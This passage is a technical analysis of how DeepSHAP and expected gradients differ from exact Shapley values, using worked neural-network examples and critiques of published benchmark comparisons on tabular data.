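The Rescale rule gives feature $a$ two thirds of the total in every row, because $a$'s weighted change is twice $b$'s. The exact share rises from two thirds to three quarters, then falls to a half. When $t$ is 2 or more, neither feature can turn the neuron on alone, so the Shapley value gives them equal credit whatever their weights. Rescale therefore gives $a$ too little at $t = 1$ and too much at $t = 2$, so no fixed correction in favour of large or small inputs would remove the error.

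Features with opposing effects cause a different failure. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b - 1)$, a alone raises the output to 1, and adding b brings it back to 0. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so the Rescale multiplier is 0 and DeepSHAP assigns 0 to both features.

DeepLIFT introduced the RevealCancel rule to handle such cases. It groups the inputs that raise $z$ separately from those that lower it, computes exact Shapley values for the two groups, and splits each group's value proportionally among its members. Here each group has one member, so the rule returns 0.5 and −0.5. Chen and colleagues call this a two-partition approximation and the Rescale rule a one-partition approximation. More groups are possible, but the computation grows exponentially with their number. RevealCancel does not correct the errors in the table,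 because both features there raise $z$ and so fall in the same group.

### Composition error

Now put a second neuron on top of the first:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$$

The input is again (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0).

| Features present | 2a + b − 1 | h | h − 1 | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
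| a and b | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever feature enters second raises $y$ from 0 to 1, so the exact Shapley values of $y$ are 0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose one instead computes the exact values layer by layer. In the lower layer, a gets 1.5 of the change in $h$ and b gets 0.5. The upper layer's only input is $h$, so $h$ gets the whole change in $y$, which is 1. Since $h$ changes by 2, each unit of $h$ is worth 1/2, and multiplying gives a 0.75 and b 0.25. Each result differs from the feature's exact Shapley value for the whole network by 0.25, even though the values within each layer are exact.

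The separate orders show where this goes wrong.

| Order | Change in h from a | Change in y from a | Change in h from b | Change in y from b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, then b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b, then a | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A unit of $h$ contributes 1/3 to $y$ on average when it comes from $a$ and 1 when it comes from $b$, because $b$ only moves $h$ in the range where $y$ responds. DeepSHAP multiplies through the layers, which applies the average rate of 1/2 to both features. The chain rule of calculus works because the derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ at a given point is the same whichever input moved $h$. Shapley values average over many points, and the features don't move $h$ through the same ones. As Ancona and colleagues put it, the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values.

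DeepSHAP uses the Rescale rule in both layers, with multipliers of 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 1/3, so a gets 0.67 and b gets 0.33. These attributions are closer to the exact Shapley values than those from multiplying the exact multipliers of each layer. For a, the composition error is +0.25 and the lower layer's error is −0.08, for a total of +0.17. The partial cancellation is specific to this example, but it means that making a single layer more accurate can make the final attribution worse.

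The boundary between the two kinds of error also depends on what counts as a layer. Lundberg and Lee treat a neuron's weighted sum and its activation function as separate components, and combining the exact Shapley values of the two gives the Rescale rule. Under that division, the errors in the first table are also composition errors. Treating the whole neuron as one unit is still useful because a better rule for the neuron, such as RevealCancel, can reduce the first kind of error but not the second.

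A related case is Shallow ShapNet, a network designed to make its own Shapley values easy to compute. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists it as free of bias, but not Deep ShapNet, which stacks such layers.

### When the error vanishes

DeepSHAP is exact for linear models, with a small exception for the formula in the paper on series of models. That formula divides by the change in each intermediate value and sets the quotient to zero when the change is zero. If $h = a - b$ and $y = 2h$, then $h$ is 0 at both the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The formula gives both features 0, but their exact Shapley values are 2 and −2. DeepLIFT's multipliers avoid this problem because the multiplier of a linear layer is its weight, even when the change is zero.

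The error also vanishes for an additive model built from a separate subnetwork for each feature:

$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_n(x_n)$$

DeepSHAP is exact when the network's output is a sum of subnetworks $g_i(x_i)$ that each take one feature, however deep or nonlinear they are. DeepSHAP's attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, so each subnetwork's only feature gets the full $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$. This is also the exact Shapley value, since switching feature $i$ changes the output by the same amount in every coalition. For the same reason, DeepSHAP is exact on any network when only one feature differs from the baseline.

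Outside these cases, features interact in any neuron that depends on more than one of them and crosses its threshold. DeepSHAP can then differ from the Shapley value, but it doesn't always, as the row for $t = 1.5$ shows.

### Different networks for the same function

Exact Shapley values depend only on the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same output for every input have the same Shapley values. This property is called implementation invariance. Ancona and colleagues note that DeepLIFT lacks it, crediting earlier work by Sundararajan and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that their method does not guarantee it.

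A small function is enough to show the effect. Let $f(a,b)$ be the largest of a, b and 1. A ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers as $\max(p, q) = q + \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$, and it can make the comparisons in different orders:

- Network A first finds the larger of a and b, then compares it with 1.
- Network B first finds the larger of b and 1, then compares it with a.

With input (3, 2) and baseline (0, 0), both networks output 1 with no features present, 3 with only a, 2 with only b, and 3 with both. The exact Shapley values are therefore 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b.

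In network A, the first neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, which goes from 0 to 1 with a multiplier of 1. Feature b adds 2 directly but subtracts 2 through this neuron, so its credit is 0. The larger of a and b goes from 0 to 3, and after the comparison with 1, the output changes by 2. DeepSHAP therefore attributes 2 to a and 0 to b.

In network B, the larger of b and 1 goes from 1 to 2 while b changes by 2, which gives a multiplier of 1/2. When this value is subtracted from a, the difference goes from −1 to 1 and the neuron's output goes from 0 to 1, so that multiplier is also 1/2. DeepSHAP assigns 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 to feature a and 2 × 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.5 to feature b, which are the exact Shapley values.

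DeepSHAP fails on network A because it runs the network only on the full input and the baseline. The first neuron outputs 1 on the full input and 0 on the baseline. It would output 3 with only a present and 0 with only b present, so in the second case nothing cancels b's direct effect. The backward pass has no access to the outputs for these two partial inputs.

DeepSHAP's error is 0.5 per feature on network A, a quarter of the change in output, and zero on network B. The error therefore depends on a network's internal wiring, and an error measured on one network can't be assumed to hold for another that makes the same predictions. Retraining from a different random start could change the error even if the predictions hardly changed. Studies that test different architectures on the same dataset may also report different errors for this reason alone. However, merging two consecutive linear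 layers into one leaves DeepSHAP's values unchanged, because the multipliers for a linear layer are its weights, and the merged layer's weights are the product of the original layers' weights.

Running networks A and B side by side and subtracting their outputs gives a network that outputs 0 for every input. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, but DeepSHAP assigns 0.5 to a and −0.5 to b. These attributions sum to the correct total of 0, so a sum check doesn't detect the error. Adding $a + b$ to the network's output gives an additive function on which DeepSHAP is still wrong, which is why the condition in the previous section requires separate subnetworks and not just an additive function.

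### Why more baselines don't remove the bias

A larger background set gives a better picture of the population that it was drawn from. It does nothing to improve the Rescale rule for any single baseline. If $e_i(x')$ is DeepSHAP's error on feature $i$ against baseline $x'$, the error over a background set of $m$ baselines is

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{x' \in D} e_i(x')$$

As $m$ grows, this settles at the average error over the population, which has no reason to be zero.

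For the one-neuron network with $t = 1$, suppose half the population is at (0, 0) and half at (1, 0). As before, DeepSHAP's value for feature a is 0.67 (the average of 1.33 and 0), and the exact marginal value is 0.75. With $m$ randomly drawn baselines, the standard error around 0.67 is $0.67/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.067 for 100 baselines and 0.021 for 1,000. The bias is −0.083 regardless of the number of baselines. At 100 baselines the noise is nearly as large as the bias, so a user might reasonably think that more baselines would fix the error. At 1,000, the estimates from different runs are fairly close to each other, but nearly all of them are too low.

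A common check is to repeat the explanation with different background samples and confirm that the results are consistent. Chen and colleagues recommend this in the 2022 paper and report that 1,000 baselines were enough for consistent results. The check measures noise from the choice of baselines, so results that pass it can still be biased.

DeepSHAP's errors against different baselines can have opposite signs, in which case averaging over baselines reduces the bias. The threshold table suggests how this could happen, since changing the baseline changes how far the neuron starts from its threshold. But the amount of cancellation depends on the network and the data, and drawing more baselines from the same population doesn't increase the expected cancellation.

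The same paper also says that a distribution of baselines avoids "bias", but "bias" there means the arbitrary effect of a single baseline, not distance from the exact Shapley value.

### Propagation through a series of models

Chen, Lundberg and Lee extended the method to pipelines in which one model's output is another's input. One of their examples is a simulated bank that predicts whether a borrower is a good risk. The bank's model uses ten features of its own plus two scores: a fraud score computed from three features and a credit score computed from nine. For a single baseline, feature $j$ of the fraud score $s$ gets

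$$\phi_j = \phi_j(s) \cdot \frac{\phi_s(\text{bank})}{s(x) - s(x')}$$

where $\phi_j(s)$ is the feature's attribution within the fraud model and $\phi_s(\text{bank})$ is the score's attribution within the bank's model. The companies can compute this together without showing each other their models, provided they use the same baselines. Sampling methods would need access to the whole pipeline.

The fraud and bank models are tree ensembles, for which TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values. Every factor in the formula is therefore exact on the path through these models, so any error is composition error, as with the values 0.75 and 0.25 above. The credit model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and the attributions to its features can have both kinds of error.

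Chen and colleagues prove that the attributions sum correctly at every stage. They claim only to approximate the Shapley values unless every model in the series is linear, and they state in the journal version that the approximation is biased and that they accept the bias in exchange for speed. Their main experiments measure running time and ablation, which is how much the output changes when average values replace the features with the highest or lowest attributions. These experiments don't report the distance from exact Shapley values.

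On the bank pipeline, with 1,000 borrowers and 100 baselines, DeepSHAP came close to the best sampling methods when the top five features were ablated, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster. In another experiment, a convolutional network extracted features from MNIST images and a tree ensemble used them to recognise zeros. When the top 10% of pixels were ablated, DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and about as well as IME, a form of permutation sampling, though each sampling method used 100,000 samples.

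These results show that the attributions identify features that matter to the output, but they are weak evidence that the attributions are close to Shapley values. Ablation uses the attributions only to rank features. In the two-layer example, removing either feature takes $y$ from 1 to 0, so the exact 0.5 and 0.5, DeepSHAP's 0.67 and 0.33, and the layer-wise 0.75 and 0.25 would all get the same score. DeepSHAP beat KernelSHAP, but that can't show it is more accurate, because KernelSHAP converges to the Shapley values given enough samples and no regularisation. Chen and colleagues suspect that the software's default regularisation explains why KernelSHAP's images sometimes looked different.

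The bank pipeline has 22 features in total, which gives about 4.2 million coalitions per baseline. Calculating exact Shapley values for a few borrowers would have required a lot of computation but was feasible, and it would have measured the composition error directly.

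## Why do expected gradients depart from the Shapley value?

Expected gradients depart from the Shapley value because they average the gradient along the straight line from each baseline to the input. This line moves all features together, while the Shapley value switches them on one at a time. Expected gradients use the network's true gradient, so they avoid the error DeepSHAP makes by approximating each layer and multiplying the results.

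### Straight-line and one-at-a-time paths

Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) point out in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that the Shapley value can also be written as an average over paths. Each path starts at the baseline and moves one feature at a time to its actual value. While a feature moves, the integral of its gradient is its marginal contribution, and the other features receive no attribution because their values are fixed. Each of the $n!$ feature orders gives one such path, whereas Integrated Gradients uses only the straight line from the baseline to the input.

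Take $f(a,b) = ab^2$ at the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). The gradient is $b^2$ for a and $2ab$ for b.

| Path | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a first, then b | 0 | 1 |
| b first, then a | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average of these two) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Straight line (Integrated Gradients) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

On the one-at-a-time paths, whichever feature moves first has no effect, since the other is still zero. On the straight line $a = b = t$, the gradients with respect to a and b are $t^2$ and $2t^2$, so b gets twice as much as a at every point. The gap can be much wider for other functions of the form $f = a^p b^q$, where Integrated Gradients gives a the fraction $p/(p+q)$ of the output and the Shapley value always gives it half. For $f = ab^9$, a gets 0.1 of the output under Integrated Gradients and 0.5 under the Shapley value.

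Some researchers prefer the straight line. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses the same function with a separate third feature added, takes 1/3 and 2/3 as the ground truth, and describes the Shapley value's equal split as biased. Ward and colleagues prefer the line because one-at-a-time paths pass through corners such as (1, 0), where there may be little training data if the features are strongly correlated. They accept that one-at-a-time switching is right when intermediate values make no sense, as with half a player in a team. But people who present expected gradients as SHAP values are claiming to approximate the one-at-a-time answer, so the difference of 1/6 counts as an error.

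### From large steps to small ones

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients are opposite extremes of one calculation. Suppose we split each feature's change into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and add up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. When $m = 1$, each feature's total is its ordinary Shapley value. Belahcen and Mussard prove that for smooth functions, this total converges to Integrated Gradients as $m$ grows.

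For $ab^2$, when the steps are taken in random order, the number of $b$'s steps that come before a given step of $a$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $m$. Averaging the square of the fraction of $b$'s steps already taken gives $a$ an attribution of $(2m+1)/(6m)$, which is 0.5 for one step, 0.417 for two, 0.35 for ten and 1/3 in the limit. (Belahcen and Mussard report 0.333 at 50 steps, where this formula gives 0.337.) The limit is the Aumann–Shapley value, in the form that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives for differentiable functions.

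The same arithmetic applies to a network with many small features. If a is the average of 100 pixels and b the average of 100 others, the ordinary Shapley values of a's pixels add up to 0.335 and their Integrated Gradients to 0.333. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that take a whole function as input, relies on the general result that Shapley values on ever finer partitions of the input converge to the Aumann–Shapley value. The gap should therefore be smaller when the output depends on sums over many pixels than when it depends on a few influential columns of a table, which is the case that worried Ancona and colleagues.

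### Functions on which the two agree

On $f = ab$, the gradients along the line are both $t$, so each feature gets 1/2. This matches its Shapley value even though $f$ is a pure interaction, where neither feature has any effect alone.

The general result follows from the multilinear extension of the game theorist Guillermo Owen. Let each feature be present independently with probability $t_i$. The expected output is

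$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} t_i \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - t_j)$$

The derivative of $F$ with respect to $t_i$ is the expected marginal contribution of feature $i$. If every probability equals $t$, the other features present form the coalition $S$ with probability $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|-1}$. Averaging this over $t$ gives

$$\int_0^1 t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|-1}\,dt = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

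which is the weight of $S$ in the Shapley formula. The Shapley value is therefore what Integrated Gradients would return if one applied it to $F$ instead of the network.

$F$ is linear in each $t_i$ separately and equals the network's output at every corner, meaning every input that mixes baseline and actual values. Only one function has both properties, so a network that is itself linear in each feature separately must equal $F$. Integrated Gradients is therefore exact on such a network, however many features it multiplies together. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) derives a similar equality from the Shapley axioms. Ward and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley value for sums of single-feature terms, curved or not, and products of two features. Both attributions are linear in the function, so together these results show that Integrated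 Gradients is exact on any sum of single-feature terms and a function linear in each feature separately.

Expected gradients can therefore differ from the Shapley value only when the output is curved in a feature that also interacts with another. For example, $ab^2$ is curved in $b$, by an amount that depends on $a$. This condition doesn't guarantee a difference, though. On $a^2b^2$, both methods give each feature 1/2 because the function is symmetric in $a$ and $b$.

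A ReLU network is curved only at the thresholds of its neurons. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b-1)$, the multilinear extension is $F = a + ab$, and its gradient along the diagonal is $1+t$ for a and $t$ for b. These average to the exact Shapley values, 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the neuron's own gradients average to 1.33 and 0.67. Expected gradients can also miss an effect entirely. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-b-1)$ stays off along the whole straight line, so both features get 0, as they did with DeepSHAP, instead of 0.5 and −0.5.

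Expected gradients also depend on how the data record a feature. Suppose a dataset stores $c = b^2$ instead of $b$. The same model is then $ac$, and Integrated Gradients gives $a$ and $c$ 1/2 each. Taking the logarithm of an income column can therefore change the expected gradients of an otherwise equivalent model. Ward and colleagues note that such a nonlinear transformation does not change the Shapley value. Standardising the column does not change the expected gradients, because Integrated Gradients is unaffected when a feature is shifted or rescaled. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) illustrates this property with Fahrenheit and Celsius.

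If features a and b can only be 0 or 1, then $ab$ and $ab^2$ are equal on every possible input, so they have the same Shapley values. Their Integrated Gradients differ, because these gradients depend on the network's behaviour at inputs like (0.5, 0.5) that never occur.

### Bias and sampling noise

Expected gradients have sampling noise as well as bias. In the $ab^2$ example, one random draw gives feature a the value $t^2$, with mean 1/3 and standard deviation

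$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} - \tfrac{1}{9}} \approx 0.30$$

By the fourth draw, the standard error is already smaller than the magnitude of the bias. After 200 draws, the standard error is 0.02 and the bias is −0.17, and the root mean squared error, which combines the two, is 0.168. Using 20,000 draws takes a hundred times the computation and lowers the root mean squared error only to 0.167.

With a single baseline, evenly spaced points on the line remove the noise faster than random ones. Ten midpoints give an attribution of 0.3325, which is very close to the value the estimate converges to, but that value differs from the Shapley value.

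Sampling noise alone can also cause a large error. Suppose the output depends on one feature and rises from 0 to 1 as that feature goes from 0.50 to 0.51. Expected gradients have no bias here because there is no interaction. But the gradient is 100 on one hundredth of the line and 0 elsewhere, so the standard error after 200 draws is 0.70. There is a 13% chance that every draw misses the steep part and the estimate is exactly 0. If the rise is a true jump, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and more draws won't correct the estimate. Mei and Lin raise this problem for risk models that sort balances or loan attributes into buckets.

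They suggest using fixed random seeds, standard errors, and the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in output as diagnostics. These help with noise but would not reveal the bias on $ab^2$.

### Averaging over a background set

As with DeepSHAP, the bias over a background set is the average of the biases against its members. For $ab^2$ at the input $(x_a, x_b)$ with baseline $(a', b')$, the error on feature a works out at

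$$e_a = -\tfrac{1}{6}(x_a - a')(x_b - b')^2$$

and the error on b is its opposite. The sign depends on whether a is above or below its baseline value. With the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0), the errors for the input (1, 1) are −1/6 and +1/6, so they cancel and expected gradients are exact.

Most background sets are less symmetric. If a and b are independent in the background, the average error is proportional to the distance between $x_a$ and the mean of a. It is zero when $x_a$ equals the mean and largest for inputs with extreme values of a, which are often the ones people want explained.

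When the two features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the marginal Shapley value of a at (1, 1) is 0.333 and the expected gradient is 0.306, an error of 8%. The error was 33% against the single baseline (0, 0), and it is 14% if the two features are always equal in the background. This fits the argument by Ward and colleagues that straight-line attributions should come closer to Shapley values when the baselines are spread uniformly and independently, though they think the differences probably rarely cancel completely.

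In an experiment by Ward and colleagues, the two methods still disagreed after averaging over baselines. They trained a tree ensemble on 600 points in two dimensions, concentrated along the diagonal, and used the same points as baselines. Their straight-line method was Generalized Integrated Gradients, which extends Integrated Gradients to the jumps in trees. At first, both this method and the Shapley value gave the two features nearly equal attributions. After they added 200 scattered points to the training data, one feature was up to six times as important as the other by Shapley value, while the straight-line attributions changed much less. Ward and colleagues work at the company Zest AI, favour the straight-line method, and chose the data to bring out the difference, so the factor of six doesn't show how large the difference would be for typical networks.

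### Noise added to the input

Some implementations of GradientSHAP can add Gaussian noise to the input before each draw. This changes the target to an average of the attributions of many nearby inputs. On $ab^2$ with baseline (0, 0) and independent noise of standard deviation $s$ on each feature, the attributions converge to $(1+s^2)/3$ and $2(1+s^2)/3$. With $s = 0.5$ they are 0.42 and 0.83. Feature a has moved towards its Shapley value and feature b away from it, and the sum is 1.25 although the output changed by 1. The noise should therefore be zero in a comparison with Shapley values of the original input, because otherwise the measured gap also includes the effect of the noise.

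### Dependence on the function alone

Unlike DeepSHAP, expected gradients are implementation invariant, because gradients depend only on the function a network computes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, makes this argument.

This makes the attributions more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. In the earlier example, the function returns the largest of a, b and 1, the input is (3, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0). Because a is larger than b along the line from the baseline to the input, Integrated Gradients gives a the full change of 2 and b nothing, however the network is built. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, which DeepSHAP returned on one of the two networks in the previous section.

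The guarantee covers only identical functions. Adding the ripple $0.01\sin(100(a-b))$ to a network changes its output by at most 0.01. With input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values also change by at most 0.01, but the Integrated Gradients attributions change by +1 for a and −1 for b, because the ripple is steep everywhere on the straight path between the two points. A varied background set would average out most of this change.

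### Bounds and measured gaps in papers from 2026

The 2026 papers do not bound the distance between expected gradients and Shapley values, though such a bound would be valuable. Mei and Lin caution that the two generally differ, but they neither bound nor measure the difference, and their paper's Results section has a heading but no text.

Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, does prove error bounds, for a new estimator that averages over coalitions and, within each one, moves the present features along a line together. The bounds concern the sampling and integration error around that estimator's own target. They also assume a function with bounded third derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks. The target itself falls short of the output change when features interact. In Fanale's example,

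$$2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 + 4x_1x_2 - x_1x_3 + 2x_2x_3$$

rises from 0 to 11 as all three features go from 0 to 1, but the attributions sum to 8.5. The function is linear in each feature, so Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on it exactly, at 3.5, 6 and 1.5. The shortfall of 2.5 is specific to the new estimator.

Belahcen and Mussard measure gaps between the ordinary Shapley value and their version with several steps per feature. In one case from the German Credit dataset, changing four features raised an applicant's score by 0.657. The score was the lowest of three models' predictions, one of them a neural network. The checking account's ordinary Shapley value was 0.333, compared with 0.439 using five steps per feature. The difference is 16% of the total change. Credit history's value fell from 0.177 to 0.093 with five steps, which moved it from second place to third.

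The order of the features differed for 17 of 138 applicants (12%). That figure is for boosted trees, whose output jumps in ways the convergence proof doesn't cover, so it can't be taken as an error rate for expected gradients on a network. The only test on a network alone used an image classifier and 109 pixels that differ between a picture of a 1 and a picture of a 7. The 25 pixels ranked highest by the many-step version largely overlapped with the 25 ranked highest by the Shapley value. When pixels were changed in order of attribution, the predicted probability of a 7 reached one half after four pixels with the many-step version and five with the Shapley value. Both rankings came from sampled permutations, so a difference of one pixel may be noise. Each of these explanations also used a single baseline, which leaves out any cancellation over a background set.

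## How far is DeepSHAP from exact values on small tabular networks?

Two studies compared DeepSHAP with exact or nearly exact Shapley values on small tabular datasets, and both reported large errors. Each study proposed a type of network that computes its own attributions, and tested DeepSHAP only on networks of that type. The results show that DeepSHAP can be badly wrong, but they are weak evidence about the size of its error on an ordinary network.

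### Shapley Explanation Networks

Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, built a network called ShapNet out of small modules. Each module contains an inner network $f$ that reads only a few features, usually two to four. With so few inputs, the module can run $f$ on every coalition and output exact Shapley values. For two features and a baseline $r$, the output for the first feature is

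$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x_1, r_2) - f(r_1, r_2)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x_1, x_2) - f(r_1, x_2)\bigr]$$

A Shallow ShapNet runs many modules in parallel and adds up their outputs. Its attributions are exact because Shapley values are linear in the function. A Deep ShapNet passes the attributions from one stage of modules to the next, where each feature is paired with a different feature. Sixteen features need four stages of eight modules for all of them to interact. The stages introduce composition error, so a Deep ShapNet's own attributions are only approximate.

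Wang and colleagues measured each estimator's error as

$$\frac{\sum_i |\hat\phi_i - \phi_i|}{n \sum_i \phi_i}$$

The score is the average absolute error per feature, divided by the total change in output. Multiplying it by $n$ gives the sum of the absolute errors as a multiple of the output change, which is easier to compare between datasets with different numbers of features.

The synthetic dataset has 16 features. Yeast has 8, used to predict where in a yeast cell a protein is located, and Breast Cancer has 30, used to predict whether a tumour is malignant. The last column of the table shows KernelSHAP with only 77 sampled coalitions.

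| Dataset | ShapNet | DeepSHAP, mean error | Standard deviation | DeepSHAP, mean × n | KernelSHAP, mean error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | Deep | 3.71 | 5.15 | 59 | 0.0049 |
| Synthetic | Shallow | 3.88 | 1.28 | 62 | 0.0041 |
| Yeast | Deep | 0.307 | 0.358 | 2.5 | 0.015 |
| Yeast | Shallow | 0.516 | 0.894 | 4.1 | 0.013 |
| Breast Cancer | Deep | 0.120 | 0.036 | 3.6 | 0.037 |
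| Breast Cancer | Shallow | 0.058 | 0.246 | 1.7 | 0.022 |

In every row, DeepSHAP's absolute errors add up to more than the whole change in output. KernelSHAP's mean error is lower by a factor of about 3 on Breast Cancer, 20 to 40 on Yeast, and more than 700 on the synthetic data. The Yeast comparison favours KernelSHAP because 77 samples can cover almost a third of the 256 coalitions. The difference for the Shallow ShapNet on Breast Cancer may be due to chance, since with 50 trials the standard error of DeepSHAP's mean is about 0.035, as large as the difference.

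The reference values are accurate enough for these comparisons. They are exact for Yeast. For the other two datasets, Wang and colleagues used KernelSHAP with 2^16 samples, which equals the number of coalitions of 16 features but is a tiny fraction of the number for 30. A separate KernelSHAP run with 2^14 samples differed from the Breast Cancer reference by less than 0.001 on average, far less than DeepSHAP did.

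DeepSHAP's usual speed advantage was small here. On an untrained Deep ShapNet with 16 features, KernelSHAP with 77 samples took 1.6 times as long as DeepSHAP. On an ordinary network with eight layers of 1,800 units, KernelSHAP took 2.4 times as long.

### Problems with the metric

The metric divides by the signed change in output, which can be negative or zero, as it is for the earlier neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b - 1)$. When the output is lower at the input than at the baseline, the score is negative, however large the errors are. When scores are averaged over many inputs, a few tiny denominators can make the mean very large, and negative scores can cancel positive ones.

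Classifiers make this worse because they have one output per class, each with its own denominator. Wang and colleagues computed the score for each class and weighted it by the class's predicted probability. The scores of some classes will usually fall between the baseline and the input, so the mean of 0.307 for Yeast could be too high or too low as a measure of the typical error. The standard deviations for Yeast are larger than the means, which is consistent with an average that depends heavily on a few trials.

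Tests on untrained networks show how badly the metric can fail. Wang and colleagues argued that the error depends only on the explanation method, so a network with random weights is a fair test. Over 100 trials, DeepSHAP's mean error was 0.802 on Shallow ShapNets and 0.0000289 on Deep ShapNets. The second mean isn't good evidence of near-perfect accuracy, because its reported standard deviation is 5.23. A hundred non-negative numbers can't have a standard deviation more than ten times their mean, which here would be 0.00029.

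Negative scores could explain this only if they happened to cancel the positive ones almost exactly. With a standard deviation of 5.23, the mean of 100 trials has a standard error of about 0.52, so it would rarely fall within 0.00003 of zero. Alternatively, one of the tables may contain an error. KernelSHAP's results on the same untrained Deep ShapNets make no sense either, with a mean error of 1,420 for 77 samples and 213,000 for the software's default of about 2,000. None of the figures for untrained Deep ShapNets are a sound basis for judging an estimator.

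The argument for testing untrained networks is also doubtful. DeepSHAP's error depends on how a network is wired and where its neurons cross their thresholds, and training changes those thresholds. Among the Shallow ShapNets, the mean error ranged from 0.058 on Breast Cancer to 3.88 on the synthetic data, and the errors for the untrained networks fell between these values.

### The near-additive synthetic target

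The largest errors come from the synthetic data, where the networks learned to predict

$$\prod_{i=1}^{16} v_i + \sum_{i=1}^{16} v_i^2 + 0.05\,\epsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. The product makes all 16 features interact only slightly, because its absolute value can't exceed 0.5^16, or about 0.000015. The noise term's standard deviation is more than 3,000 times that limit. The target is therefore almost purely additive, and no network could learn the product from such data.

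The fitted models support this. A generalized additive model, which has no interactions, reached a loss of 0.00336, compared with 0.00337 for the Deep ShapNet and 0.00311 for the Shallow ShapNet. KernelSHAP is exact on additive functions once it has enough different coalitions, and with 77 samples its errors were only 6% to 8% of the average attribution. The trained ShapNets must therefore be nearly additive, so DeepSHAP's error of 3.7 to 3.9 is not evidence that interactions in the data cause large errors.

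Small denominators are also an unlikely cause if the baseline was zero, the centre of the input range. The sum of squares would then average 1.33 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so it would rarely be near zero. The average attribution would be 0.083, while DeepSHAP's average error per feature would be around 5. But Wang and colleagues do not state which baseline they used for the tabular tests. If it was a random input, the change in output could be close to zero.

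DeepSHAP can be wrong on an additive function if the network computes it through parts that cancel, as in the earlier example of two networks with identical outputs. Deep ShapNets contain many such parts. Each module runs its inner network on inputs that mix actual and baseline values, such as $f(x_1, r_2)$. This term enters $\phi_1$ with a weight of +1/2 and $\phi_2$ with −1/2. A Shallow ShapNet adds $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, so the term cancels in both the output and DeepSHAP's backward pass. In a Deep ShapNet, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ go into different modules with different multipliers, so DeepSHAP also passes credit through the mixed terms.

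This can't explain the error of 3.88 on the Shallow ShapNet, where the mixed terms should cancel and DeepSHAP should return the same attributions as on a plain sum of small ReLU networks. A software fault is one possible cause. A ShapNet may run the same inner layers several times for one prediction, and an implementation that stores only each layer's latest activations would then compute the wrong multipliers. Wang and colleagues do not report a sum check, which might have revealed such a fault.

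### HarsanyiNet

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, compared DeepSHAP with exact values on a different special architecture. It relies on a formula by the economist John Harsanyi, who divided a game's payoff into one amount for each coalition. A coalition's amount, $I(S)$, is the part of $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$ that no smaller coalition accounts for:

$$I(S) = v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{L \subsetneq S} I(L), \qquad I(\varnothing) = 0$$

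The Shapley value splits each amount equally among the coalition's members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

In the one-neuron example, $I(\{a\})$ is 1, $I(\{b\})$ is 0 and $I(\{a,b\})$ is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. Feature a therefore gets 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and b gets 1/2, as before.

Each unit of a HarsanyiNet represents one coalition. An AND gate sets the unit to zero if any feature in its coalition is absent, and the network's output is a weighted sum of all the units. One forward pass therefore gives every $I(S)$ that the network uses, which is enough to compute the exact Shapley values.

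The tabular networks had three blocks of 100 neurons each. Census has 12 features, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and TV News has 10, used to predict whether a clip is a commercial. Chen, Lou and colleagues computed the reference values by enumerating all coalitions. They also tested FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict Shapley values. The errors below are RMSEs calculated for each input and then averaged.

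| Dataset | Features | DeepSHAP | FastSHAP | HarsanyiNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census | 12 | 0.701 | 0.270 | 0.00000002 |
| Yeast | 8 | 1.311 | 0.467 | 0.00000003 |
| TV News | 10 | 0.758 | 0.526 | 0.00000006 |

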